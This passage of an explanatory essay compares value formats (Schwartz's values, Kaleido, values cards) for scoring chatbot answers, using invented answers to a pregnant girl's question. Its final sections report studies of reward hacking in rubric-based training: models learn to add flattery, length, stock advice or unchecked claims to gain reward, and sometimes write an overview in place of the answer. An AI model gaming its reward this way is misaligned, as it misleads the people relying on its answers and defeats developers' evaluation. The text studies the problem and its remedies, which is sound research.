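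The 53 percent figure probably understates the connection. The short questionnaire has only two portraits for most values, and the language model's conversion adds errors. The researchers also selected questions on which several orders of priority are reasonable, where a general profile should help least. But a developer who wants a chatbot to handle contested questions would face the same difficulty.

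### From a card to a category

Translating values cards into Schwartz's values looks easier than the reverse, because someone could read each card and assign it to one of his ten values. No study seems to have done this. The nearest is the conversion by Yao and colleagues, but their participants mostly chose from a list and weren't interviewed. In *SOLAR* (2025), GPT-4o named the values in people's comments in its own words, then matched those names to Schwartz's categories in response to a second prompt. Parappan and Henao did something similar with ValuePrism's entries.

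Schwartz has evidence that most values would fit under one of his ten basic values. Researchers in 18 countries added items they thought his survey lacked, and assigned each one in advance to one of the ten. The added items correlated with the existing ones as expected, and no new basic value emerged. Those items were single words or phrases, though, whereas a values card is a list of things to notice.

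Schwartz's survey counts honesty as benevolence, but perhaps only one of the three honesty cards would be coded that way. Honest Exchange could go under benevolence, or under universalism because it involves understanding another person's view. Embodied Authenticity fits self-direction best. Epistemic Humility is about evidence, not accepting your lot, so self-direction or universalism would be more sensible than tradition. A judge who goes by the title might still choose tradition, where the Common Cause Foundation map has "Humble" close to "Accepting my portion in life". If you surveyed a group and also coded its cards, you could get different results for how benevolent it is.

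The coding therefore depends on the judge, and researchers need to check whether judges agree. In Chetvergov and colleagues' study, two readers of the same short text chose the same value 62.4 percent of the time. With ten equally common values, two people guessing would agree about 10 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for guessing, is then (0.624 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or 0.58. At 62.4 percent agreement, two people coding the 85 cards would disagree about 32 of them. Cards give a judge more detail than a short text does, which might raise agreement, but the study kept only the clearest texts, which might have raised it too.

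Letting judges choose several values for each card would remove some of the disagreement. Asking them whether a finished label fits would remove more, which is probably part of why psychologists accepted 95 percent of Parappan and Henao's labels. Using several language models as judges isn't enough either, because they can share an odd reading, as the five models did with Zhang and colleagues' question about friends.

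Even a perfectly coded card has no score for how important a value is to someone, so you would learn that Ana's honesty involves benevolence but not whether benevolence matters more to her than security. You could count the cards in each category to get a rough profile of a group, but you couldn't reconstruct one person's scores.

### Two people with the same card

Suppose Ana and Ben both have the Honest Exchange card. The singer asks each of them to tell her mother, who couldn't come to the wedding, that it went beautifully. Both notice that this would give the mother a false impression. Ana refuses, but Ben says it because he won't let his friend down.

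They hold the same value by the test for cards. Schwartz's survey records the difference in their ratings for "honest" and "loyal", but averaging the items removes it. ValuePrism would probably list honesty as a reason against the lie and loyalty as a reason for it. Kaleido could weigh the two, but it would use the same weights for everyone.

Klingefjord and colleagues would look for a card that balances honesty and loyalty and that both Ana and Ben would consider wiser than their own. If there isn't one, the moral graph contains no recommendation, which they say happens about 4 percent of the time. That figure comes from three questions and from votes on stories that GPT-4 wrote, so it may not apply to friends who have fallen out over a lie.

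Edelman's idea that policies compete for attention suggests a different answer. Ben might follow his honesty card when a friend asks for his opinion and a loyalty card when a friend needs his support. He wouldn't need to rank the cards, because his priorities would show in when he uses each one. This seems a fair description of how people behave. But the cards in the study don't state when they apply, since the study records contexts on the arrows of the moral graph.

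Asking people to rank their values is more direct, and Yao and colleagues found that the order carries some information. A language model judged 95.3 percent of participants' answers to be consistent with the values they had chosen. When the researchers swapped each person's top two values and left the answer alone, this fell to 84.5 percent, and the share of answers that clearly followed the order fell from 34.9 to 12.5 percent. But most answers don't clearly show which value came first. Ana and Ben could give the singer much the same reply for years before she asked for something that showed the difference.

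### A card nobody else could hold

A card can also be too specific. If Ana's card included the line "PAUSES before my sister changes the subject", that might be the truest line on the card, and it would help Ana a great deal in one conversation. But it depends on her particular sister, so by the test for cards, Ana would be the only person who holds that value.

An interviewer could broaden the line to "signs that someone would rather not hear more". Thousands of people might attend to those signs, which would still help at the wedding. Broadening it again gives "be tactful", which doesn't help you know what to look for. Klingefjord and colleagues say they can adjust how specific the cards are, since a language model writes them. They count this as an advantage because it helps the cards apply to new situations. It also means the figure of six people per card partly reflects their settings.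 Different instructions to GPT-4 might have produced 30 cards or 300 from the same participants.

Researchers could avoid some of this by counting the people who recognise a card as their own as well as those who produce it. Participants in the card study saw cards from other people and selected 38 percent of them as wise to use, so hundreds of people could hold a value that only one person wrote down. However, people may recognise themselves in almost anything agreeable.

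### Comparing people or guiding an answer

The best argument for abstract records is that they make people comparable. If nobody can count how many people hold a value, nobody can disprove a small group's claim that everyone shares it. Abstract scores also predict some behaviour. In an experiment Schwartz describes, 90 participants in Israel decided how to divide money between themselves and another student. Among those who rated benevolence high and power low, 87 percent chose the cooperative option, compared with 35 to 43 percent in the other groups. Benevolence and power are on opposite sides of his circle, so scores on the two helped predict the choice. The singer's question involves a conflict between two parts of benevolence, so the scores don't help there.

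The argument for specific records is that agreement on a word or a verdict can hide a disagreement. Yao and colleagues describe two participants who both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The participant from Singapore cared about whether information is accurate and verifiable, while the participant from China stressed social harm, public safety and order. A record of their verdicts would show them agreeing, but they might well disagree over an accurate report that was likely to cause a panic.

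A researcher who can keep only one format should probably keep the more specific one, the values cards. Cards can be coded now and recoded when someone devises better categories, but they can't be recovered from scores. The cards mainly lack a record of how much each value matters, which an interviewer could get with one or two more questions.

Yao and colleagues did collect both kinds of record from the same people. They gave participants a list of values for each question, which made the specific part manageable and the answers easier to compare. Participants could add their own values, but people who start from a list are less likely to come up with something like Ana's line about her sister.

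## Scoring a chatbot's answer with each format

In one question from the values-card study, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks a chatbot what she should do. This question is a good test of whether each format can help a judge choose between two answers. Here are two invented ones.

- Answer A: "This is your decision, and nobody should make it for you. A clinic can explain every option, including continuing the pregnancy, and give you time to think."
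- Answer B: "You don't have to work this out alone. Is there an older woman you trust, perhaps at church, who has faced something like this? Ask her what she wishes she had known at your age."

Neither answer tells her what to choose, and a decent adviser might give either. Klingefjord and colleagues use the same question to show how little a one-word value helps. A judge who had only the word "freedom" would approve of Answer A, but would also have to approve of a reply telling her to do whatever she likes. "Tradition" fits Answer B, but it fits just as well with a reply saying that her church forbids abortion and there is nothing to discuss.

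The scores in the following examples are also invented. The examples show how each method produces a verdict and what could reverse it, but not which answer is better.

### Distance from a target profile

To use Schwartz's values, a developer picks a target score for each value and has a language model score how strongly each answer expresses each value. The answer whose scores are closer to the target is rated better. This example uses four of the ten values and a scale from −10 to 10.

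| Value | Target | Answer A | Answer B | A's distance | B's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 6 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Self-direction | 4 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Security | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Tradition | −2 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Total | | | | 9 | 12 |

Answer A wins, so the training algorithm would receive either the two scores, −9 for A and −12 for B, or just the information that A is better. If the target for tradition were 5 instead of −2, Answer B would win with −5 to A's −12, so the result depends on whose profile the developer chose. That profile could be the public average or the girl's own, but she has said only that she is Christian.

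Kim and colleagues show one way to fill that gap. They built value profiles for 22 demographic groups from 5 percent of the data in a collection of opinion survey questions, then used the profiles to predict the groups' other answers. In three models, the profiles raised average accuracy by 2.3 to 4.5 percentage points compared with naming only the group. One model's accuracy in predicting religious groups' answers rose from 44.5 to 57.4 percent. A profile of Christians would therefore give a chatbot a bit more information than the word "Christian" does, but it would still describe a group and not this girl.

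The scores are also noisy. When Kim and colleagues asked models to rate texts directly on this 20-point scale, rewording the instructions changed a rating by 3.6 points on average. A change of that size in A's benevolence score would be enough to make B the winner. Having models rank texts against each other reduced the average change to 2.3 points, but two changes of that size could still reverse the result.

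Adding up the distances treats seven points of tradition as equal to seven points of benevolence, but the two may not be comparable. Kim and colleagues calculated their scores separately for each value, and they warn that the scores don't form a single scale across values.

There is plenty of data for this method: Kim and colleagues scored 10,000 texts for each value, and their scores differed from human ratings by an average of only 1.4 points. It is harder to control what else changes. Benevolence has the highest target in the example, and when Kim and colleagues asked for several values at once, the strongest one dominated. Benevolence is also close to tradition on Schwartz's circle, so a chatbot that learned to express more benevolence might express more tradition too, though the target for tradition is below zero. A chatbot could also raise its tradition score just by mentioning church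 in every answer, whether or not this helped anyone.

### Relevance times valence

Kaleido, the model that Sorensen and colleagues trained on ValuePrism, takes a short description of an action or situation, so somebody first has to describe what each answer does. If they enter the act the girl is asking about, "having an abortion", both answers get the same score, which applies to abortion rather than to either answer. A language model could instead describe Answer A as "telling a pregnant girl that the decision is hers" and Answer B as "encouraging a pregnant girl to confide in an older woman".

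In the table, the first number in each product is relevance. The second is valence, which here means the probability of "supports" minus the probability of "opposes".

| Entry | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.90 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 |
| Compassion | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.90 |
| Religious faith | 0.5 × −0.6 = −0.30 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 |
| Right to life | 0.4 × −0.5 = −0.20 | Not listed |
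| Right to privacy | Not listed | 0.5 × −0.4 = −0.20 |
| Total | 0.80 | 1.10 |

This time Answer B scores higher. The training algorithm would receive the two totals, while the developer could see from the table what produced them. If the developer gave religious faith and the right to life a weight of zero, Answer A would score higher, 1.30 to 0.80. Those weights would amount to taking a side on abortion, but anyone who inspected them would notice.

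The main weakness is that Kaleido scores a description of the answer, not its wording. If a chatbot rewrote Answer B as "You're too young to decide this. Go and ask an older woman," a model might well give it the same description, and it would then get the same score, although the girl would feel quite differently about it. The describing model's choice of words matters too. "Leaving a pregnant girl to decide alone" is a fair but hostile summary of Answer A, and Kaleido would probably count compassion as opposing it. A chatbot trained on these scores would learn to write whatever the describing model summarises favourably. The total also grows with the number of supporting entries, so an answer that does several mildly good things can beat one that does a single important thing well.

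Kaleido learned from about 349,000 ValuePrism examples for relevance and 175,000 for valence, far more than the number of cards in the values-card study. But these examples pair values with actions, and a chatbot's answer is a different kind of text. Sorensen and colleagues also say they designed the system to model values and not to make judgements, and restrict the data and the model to research. Because Kaleido's relevance scores matched people's judgements so weakly, it would be unwise to use them to train a chatbot that gives advice on abortion.

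### Checking each line of a card

Klingefjord and colleagues list four criteria that participants in their study gave for this question. They compare two of the criteria with "freedom" and "agency", and the other two with "authority" and "tradition". If each pair were a short card, a judge could score the answers from 0 to 1 on each line of the card.

| Card | Line, shortened | Answer A | Answer B |
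|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Encourage her to make her own choice, with no other agenda | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Autonomy | Help her find actions that affirm her autonomy | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Life experience | Help her find wiser, more experienced people in her life | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Life experience | Help her see her life through the eyes of someone older | 0.0 | 0.8 |

Answer A scores higher on the autonomy card, with an average of 0.75 to Answer B's 0.45, while Answer B scores higher on the life experience card, 0.85 to 0.05.

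The lines give a judge much more detail than "freedom" or "tradition" did. A reply saying that her church forbids abortion would now score badly on both cards, because it neither leaves the choice to her nor helps her find anyone to talk to. A judge can also say what is wrong with an answer. Answer A sends her to a clinic, whose staff may be wise but aren't people in her life. Adding a sentence that asks whom she trusts would fix that. The training algorithm could receive a score for each line, an average, or a comparison between the answers.

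The result now depends on which card the system fetches. In a demonstration by Klingefjord and colleagues, a language model summarised the conversation so far as one or more short contexts, such as "When advising someone in distress". It then looked for similar contexts in the moral graph and took the highest-ranked cards for those contexts. The girl's message could match a context about distress, faith or a difficult decision, and each might lead to a different card.

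The graph's ranking offers some protection, since "Religious Adherence", for example, would rank below "Faith-anchored personal growth" in the part of the graph about religion. But the ranking doesn't help if the system has picked the wrong context. Klingefjord and colleagues point out that contexts change during a conversation, so a different card would apply if the girl started to panic. This is sensible, though it doesn't settle which card should guide the reply to her first message. They also say that language models are already good at identifying contexts, but give no figures.

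The demonstration is weak evidence. It is a single conversation in which one of the researchers plays a parent whose child refuses to take Ritalin, and GPT-4 replies with the help of cards from the study. For comparison, the researchers show Claude 2.1 picking vague principles from its constitution. However, the two chatbots were different models with different instructions, so the cards may not explain the whole difference. GPT-4 also read the cards during the conversation rather than being trained on them, so the demonstration shows that cards can guide a capable model but not that they can be used to train one.

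The study produced only 85 cards for three questions, but a chatbot for the public would face thousands of kinds of situation. Cards are also easy to game, because most lines name something to include. A chatbot could add "talk to an older person you trust" to every answer, even when a girl is afraid of the older people in her life. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that contexts limit this, since no card applies everywhere, but they accept that it could still happen within one context.

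### Proposals for training on cards

Klingefjord and colleagues describe two ways to train a model on a moral graph with standard tuning methods, and say that both need more work.

One way to score a chatbot's answers with values cards is to rate how well each answer follows a card. The system identifies the context, fetches the top card for it, and has people or a language model do the rating. The ratings work like the comparisons in constitutional AI, with a card in place of a general principle. This method takes more steps than constitutional AI because the system has to find the context and card again at every turn of a conversation.

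The other method ranks answers by the cards that produced them. For each card that applies in a context, a model writes an answer that follows it. Answers from wiser cards rank higher, and a reward model learns to predict this order. If participants had judged the life experience card wiser than the autonomy card, an answer like B would always rank above an answer like A.

Ranking answers by card makes better use of the moral graph, because its arrows become training data, but it is riskier. A clumsy answer written from the wiser card would rank above a kind and helpful answer written from the other card, and the reward model would be trained on that mistake. Rating each answer against its card would catch the clumsy answer if the card's lines cover what is wrong with it. The two methods could be combined by using the ratings to remove answers that don't follow their own card before ranking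 the rest.

The Meaning Alignment Institute has also said on its website that communities can use moral graphs to fine-tune a language model, but it gave no results. In 2024 Klingefjord and colleagues wrote that they were already fine-tuning a model on a new, larger graph.

### The model that the institute trained

That year the Meaning Alignment Institute released *WiseLLama-8B*, a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, tuned on synthetic data. Edelman and Klingefjord collected or generated questions of three types, which they call harmful, heavy and exploratory. A language model then reasoned about the user's situation, worked out what would be worth attending to in it, and wrote an answer that took this into account. The two then tuned Llama on these answers and on comparisons between answers.

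WiseLLama was trained on records very similar to values cards, but a language model wrote them, and they weren't based on interviews. In this respect, WiseLLama is closer to ValuePrism than to the study of 500 Americans. It is open to the same objection as ValuePrism, that a model generated the descriptions of what people care about. The institute warns that its synthetic data may not match real ethical considerations.

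In *Wise AI*, a funding proposal, Klingefjord had already planned to generate synthetic data based on the theories behind the moral graph and then fine-tune a model on it. He promised an open model, a dataset and an academic paper. The institute published the model and the data, but its page for WiseLLama says that no paper accompanies them. Klingefjord also wrote that if the project failed, the most likely reason would be that a moral graph had to be much bigger than expected to improve on existing methods. WiseLLama doesn't test this, because it doesn't use a moral graph elicited from people.

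WiseLLama puts hidden markers around parts of its answers, each naming a kind of situation and the consideration that applies to it. In the institute's example, a sentence recommending extreme sports carries a marker for "forbidden thrills" and for feelings of being fully alive. The markers would be useful whatever the source of the model's cards, because they let a reader check whether the consideration suits the question. But the model generates the markers along with the rest of its text, so they don't prove that the consideration led to the advice. Someone could test this by changing the consideration and seeing whether the advice changes too.

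The institute had 78 crowd workers evaluate the model's answers to questions it hadn't seen in training. They found the answers more interesting and novel, but the institute doesn't regard this as conclusive. An answer can also be interesting without following a card. For the girl's question, you would want to know whether the answers helped her find people to talk to, or left the decision to her, more often than ordinary Llama's do.

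Nobody seems to have published a model trained on cards from interviews, so the format's central claim is untested. That claim is that cards from interviews should produce better or more widely accepted answers than cards a language model makes up.

### Training on checklists

The nearest evidence comes from checklists, which also split the judgement of an answer into smaller ones. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), researchers used a language model to write checklists for 130,000 requests people had sent to chatbots. Each item is a yes-or-no question, such as whether the text contains three commas, and is weighted by importance.

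The researchers used the checklists in four steps:

1. The model they wanted to improve wrote two answers to each request.
2. A larger model scored each answer on each item from 0 to 100. It did this 25 times, and the researchers took the average. Where a program could check an item exactly, they averaged in the program's result.
3. The weighted average over the items decided which answer was better. The researchers kept only the 40 percent of pairs that differed most on at least one item.
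4. They tuned the model directly on these comparisons.

The next table shows how well Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, followed detailed instructions on two benchmarks, depending on how the better answers were chosen during tuning.

| What chose the better answers | IFEval | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further tuning | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| A judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 |
| Skywork, a reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 |
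| ArmoRM, a reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 |
| A judge with a checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 |

For values cards, the informative comparison is between the judges with and without a checklist. Both were the same model with nearly the same instructions, but tuning made Qwen worse when the judge had no checklist and better when it had one. This supports the idea behind a card's lines, that a judge does better when it is told what to look for. Part of the gain probably came from the checking programs, though, and no program can check whether an answer helps a girl see her life from an older perspective. The paper's title is also a bit too strong, since Skywork beat the checklists by a wide margin on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general conversation.

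Even with checklists, the models in early experiments sometimes took a shortcut and wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers then added a requirement to every checklist, with the maximum weight, that the answer address the request directly and have a suitable tone. Cards would probably need a similar requirement, because the life experience card doesn't rule out answering the girl with a list of ways to find a mentor.

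The researchers also compared two ways of having a model write a checklist. They either asked for one directly or first showed the model answers of varying quality and asked how an answer could fail. When they compared the results by hand for 50 requests, they preferred the checklists based on actual answers 56 percent of the time and the direct ones 38 percent. A values card interview resembles the direct approach, since GPT-4 asks people what matters before they have seen any answers. An interviewer could instead show participants Answers A and B and ask what is wrong with each.

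A model wrote a new checklist for every request, whereas a card has to serve many people in similar situations. The researchers wanted checklist items to be objective because, in training, rewarding a bad answer often does more harm than failing to reward a good one. They also define an acceptable answer as one that satisfies every item. Few people would expect an answer to match every line of a card, and the girl might be well served by one that matched only a single line. The benchmarks measure whether a model does what the user asked, and the girl hasn't asked for anything specific enough to check.

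### How models exploit rubrics

By 2026, researchers had begun to study the problems with training models on such lists, which they usually call rubrics. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes the typical method, in which a language model grades an answer on each criterion and the reward is the weighted share of criteria the answer satisfies. Models trained this way learn to collect reward without giving better answers, which is known as reward hacking. For example, a model that starts every answer with a tidy bulleted summary will satisfy the criterion "well-organized" whatever the content.

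*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two causes of reward hacking. In the first, the judge gives credit for a criterion that the answer doesn't really meet. The researchers checked for this with three stronger judges from different developers, and found that using a better judge during training reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. In the second, the judge is right about every criterion, but the rubric leaves out something important, so a better judge doesn't help. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model from before training.

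*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports figures from Mahmoud and colleagues for what appears to be the same experiment. The judge with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of requests, while judges without it preferred the original on 78.4 percent. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, such as a particular fact about blood volume in pregnancy. Training raised the share of these things that answers included from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, but the answers did worse on things they should avoid. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, which earned more points whether or not the claims were correct.

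This is a bad sign for cards, because a card is a list of things to look for. Of the four criteria for the girl's question, only the one about having no other agenda requires a chatbot to leave something out. A chatbot trained on the other three could get full marks for an answer that named a trusted aunt, a pastor and a counsellor, and then frightened the girl with false claims about abortion. Some of the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied included advice to consult a healthcare provider, which a model can give in a stock sentence at the end. "Talk to someone with more life experience" could easily become another one.

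Other exploits depend on the answer's presentation. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and length as typical examples, and introduces a testbed in which researchers deliberately bias the judge to see what the model learns. A chatbot trained on the life experience card might say that it is helping the girl see things from an older person's perspective, and a careless judge could give it credit even if the rest of the answer doesn't help her do so.

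Some of the proposed remedies would suit values cards better than others. *Rubric Dropout* proposes removing a random part of the rubric at every training step, so that a model can't rely on one template. This works best with long rubrics. A values card has only about four lines, so removing half of them might leave a judge with little more than "strategies for instilling discipline". Adding lines about what to avoid would probably help more. An interviewer could get them by asking what kind of answer would have made things worse. The woman who wanted her card used only for fellow Christians had already answered that question without being asked.

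Developers could also apply a card less aggressively. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) uses a reward model built from a rubric to pick the best answer from an existing pool, then fine-tunes a language model on the chosen answers. It repeats this with one weight in the reward changed, such as the one for sycophancy, and trains a separate model for each setting, so the training sets differ only in the answers picked. Someone could test a single line on a card the same way, by training one model with the line about experienced people and one without it, and comparing what they tell the girl.

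It would be harder to tell whether the result was an improvement. Judges without a rubric could expose the reward hacking in these experiments partly because some of the criteria concern facts a doctor can check, such as blood volume. On the girl's question, judges without a card would rely on their own values. If they disliked the trained chatbot's answers, the chatbot might have exploited the card, or the judges might disagree with the people who wrote it.
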